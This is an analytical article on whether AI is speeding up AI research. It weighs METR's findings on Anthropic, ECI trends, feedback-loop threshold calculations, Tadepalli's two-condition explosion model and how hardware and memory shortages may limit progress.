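Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at the same time, METR wrote on 5 December. If base models had suddenly started improving faster, scores on these other tests should have risen faster too. METR's index draws on the evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

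METR's researchers suggest that a model's score depends on both how good its base model is and how well it uses a long answer. A model that can write thousands of tokens of reasoning, notice its mistakes and try again may do much better on a test even if its base model is no better at predicting text. The balance between these two abilities has changed over time in OpenAI's models. This is a hypothesis from a note that was reviewed less than METR's full reports.

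The history of OpenAI's models fits the hypothesis. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length. Kaplan also argues that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, because large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores while hardly changing the loss.

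So the ECI began rising faster when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since then, compared with about 6 points a year for models that don't reason. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, but the ECI kept rising at the same rate. If METR's hypothesis is right, gains from longer reasoning must have slowed as gains from pretraining grew. That could have kept OpenAI's models improving at the same overall rate, even though pretraining was progressing several times as fast.

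### One speed-up for each company

Reinforcement learning could also explain much of what METR found at Anthropic. The discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's ECI scores. OpenAI's scores began rising roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Nobody attributes OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Perhaps Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later and got the same benefit.

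A better training method might raise the pace of progress once, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should keep raising it. nostalgebraist thinks each company's scores rose roughly in a straight line before and after its break, though the data are sparse and noisy. A single year of scores after October 2025 isn't enough to distinguish a steady faster pace from a rising one.

Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not targeted these conditions in their reinforcement learning. If the acceleration appears mainly on the kinds of task that developers train for, it may overstate how much AI has improved at research, where tasks are often vague and success is hard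 to check.

This explanation is compatible with METR's account, which says that factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has sustained the pace since then. METR's 80% estimate deserves some weight because the people who made it saw the data, but less than a published analysis would, because the evidence that Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for crediting AI.

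### How strong the loop is

Even if AI is speeding up research, the effect may be too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong it would have to be. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the product of two effects has to exceed 1:

(index points gained per log unit of research) × (log rise in research productivity per point) > 1

The calibration implies a gain of 6.5 ECI points each time research grows by one log unit, a factor of about 2.7. For the loop to accelerate, each point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Equivalently, doubling research effort eventually adds about 4.5 points, and the loop accelerates if those points more than double research productivity.

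To estimate the actual effect, they use reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. Since coding agents appeared, that uplift had reached about fourfold while the index rose by 16 points:

ln 4 ÷ 16 = 1.39 ÷ 16 = 0.087

Each point has raised productivity by about 9%. Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives the loop a strength of 0.56, well below 1. At that strength, doubling research adds 4.5 points, which raises productivity by 48%, so each trip around the loop adds less than the last. However, Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the productivity gain per point is rising.

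For the loop to reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the uplift would have to be about 12-fold. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's staff now report the same uplift from using the company's internal models. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment of Anthropic, also gets about tenfold by working backwards from METR's estimate.

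If software used to provide half of the growth in effective compute and hardware growth hasn't changed, software must progress three times as fast to double the total pace. If software provided two thirds, it must progress 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that the speed of research grows with the square root of labour. The uplift to labour must therefore be four- to ninefold (2² to 3²). The rate at which ideas get harder to find has also increased, so she raises the estimate to about tenfold.

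The match with the staff's 12-fold figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If compute makes up two thirds of the input to research, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the uplift must be the cube of the software speed-up, or eight- to 27-fold before any adjustment for ideas getting harder to find. The staff's figure also falls within that range.

The table shows how the newer figures change Cunningham and colleagues' result. The last row assumes capability has risen seven points since their estimate, which would take half a year at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year.

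| Uplift since coding agents appeared | Index points gained | Productivity gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 16 | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| 10× | 16 | 14.4% | 0.94 |
| 12× | 16 | 15.5% | 1.01 |
| 12× | 23 | 10.8% | 0.70 |

Under the last row's assumptions, the average return is still below the threshold, but the recent return is above it. If the uplift tripled from fourfold to 12-fold over seven points, each point raised productivity by about 16%, slightly more than the feedback loop requires.

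That would be alarming if the uplift figures were reliable, but there are good reasons to doubt them. They come from different reports, possibly with different definitions, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold by March 2025 and twofold by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate AI's effect on their productivity. An early look at respondents' public output also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated. A twofold uplift over 16 points would give the loop a strength of only 0.28.

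Kwa, also of METR, infers the uplift from the increase in Anthropic's code output rather than from self-reports. Suppose coding used to take half of the staff's time and the rest of their work were a strict bottleneck. Faster coding could then at most double the amount of useful code, so a larger increase would suggest that AI was helping with more than writing code. But people write more code when it is easier to write, and a team might test many more ideas yet find good ones no more often than before.

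The uplift figures measure how much faster people work, but the threshold applies to the productivity of research as a whole, which also depends on hardware. If experimental compute makes up half of the research input and AI doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need, a 12-fold uplift in labour raises research productivity only about 3.5-fold. Every strength in the table would then halve, and the loop would be well short of sustaining itself even on the staff's figures. If better algorithms also let experiments use less compute, as Davidson argues, the strengths would fall by less than half.

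METR's estimate that progress has doubled doesn't settle whether the loop has crossed the threshold, because Anthropic's hardware and staff were both growing.

### A model with two conditions

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* replaces the single threshold with two, one for capability and one for efficiency. Efficiency gains are essential because capability gains alone can't sustain the feedback loop on a fixed supply of chips. But efficiency gains aren't enough, because the tasks that only people can do would eventually limit progress.

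In the model, research tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. Let A be the level of AI technology. The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), and the work that a unit of compute can do on automated tasks grows in proportion to A^η. The returns to research are then:

efficiency return = λη ÷ β

capability return = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

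Here λ accounts for duplicated work, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, not between researchers and compute. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. The capability return is divided by 1 − σ because each newly automated task relieves a bottleneck, and the relief is greater when other tasks can partly substitute for the missing ones.

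Tadepalli measures efficiency progress using existing estimates of how fast algorithms improve. He measures capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled every four to seven months. He assumes that the lengths of research tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks longer than a given length falls by the same proportion each time that length doubles. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the share of tasks that only people can do therefore shrinks at a constant percentage rate.

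| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates are above 1, but the estimate for efficiency is only just above. If efficiency had improved 7% more slowly than he assumes, its return would be below 1. He ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, and 49% of the runs produced an explosion, with efficiency the weaker condition in 80% of them. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Knowing only the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

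An explosion at the central estimate would also start very gently. With a return of 1.07, the growth rate of software is proportional to its level raised to the power of 0.065, so software that was 1,000 times better would be improving only about 57% faster than at the start. "Explosion" covers everything from this to the runaway growth that a return of 2.5 would produce, so the 49% doesn't estimate the probability of dramatic change.

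More importantly for hardware, the model counts only inference compute. It can show whether automated researchers would replace human ones quickly enough, but Tadepalli says it doesn't describe how a shortage of training or experimental compute could prevent an explosion. If fixed experimental compute made up half of the research input, an efficiency return of 1.07 would fall to about 0.54, and most of the interval would lie below 1. The 49% is therefore better read as the chance of an explosion if a shortage of training or experimental compute doesn't prevent one.

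Data published since Tadepalli's work do little to narrow the estimate. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't by itself imply a higher return, because the return compares progress with the research effort behind it. If AI has multiplied that effort, progress would need to have sped up enough to match. The losses of OpenAI's base models are closer to what the feedback-loop model requires, because they depend directly on how well the company trains those models. But without knowing the training compute used for each one, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs.

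### Faster progress during a memory shortage

Memory became scarce and expensive from late 2025, and Anthropic's progress apparently doubled at about the same time. Hardware may still limit how fast AI can improve.

The inference fails because the stock of hardware kept growing quickly during the shortage, and the leading developers could outbid others for it. The shortage may have raised their costs a lot without leaving them short of compute.

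Memory shortages also take time to affect researchers. Buyers agree HBM volumes about a year ahead, and the memory then has to be built into processors and the processors installed in data centres. Much of the hardware Anthropic's researchers used in 2026 probably contained memory that suppliers had promised before prices rose sharply. If 2027 is the worst year of the shortage, as SK hynix expects, the main effect on research may not have arrived yet.

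METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but compute growing at its usual rate could still have been essential. If compute makes up half of the input to research, tripling experimental compute every year raises research effort 1.7-fold a year, even with no help from AI. That contribution would disappear if the amount of hardware stopped growing, and ideas would keep getting harder to find.

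The measured speed-up provides a weak test of the ceiling argument. If Anthropic's overall progress became twice as fast with no change in hardware growth, its software progress must have become 2.5 to 3 times as fast. With 12 times the labour and α at 0.5, the ceiling formula gives a software speed-up of 1.8 if ρ is −1, 2.6 if it is −0.4, 3.0 if it is −0.2 and 3.5 if it is 0. A doubling of overall progress therefore counts against the harshest ceiling (ρ = −1), which would limit any software speed-up to twofold, but it can't distinguish a sixfold ceiling from no ceiling. At the bottom of METR's range, where overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, software progress would need to be only about 1.5 times as fast, which even the harshest ceiling would allow.

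Some of the same evidence could even support the hardware case, because extra compute may explain much of both the break in OpenAI's losses and the jump in Anthropic's scores at Mythos.

To separate the effect of better ideas from that of more chips, researchers would need data on automated research at a developer whose compute stayed fixed, and no one has published such data. The small comparisons by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han hold training compute fixed, but human researchers found nearly all the methods they tested, during years when experimental compute was growing fast.
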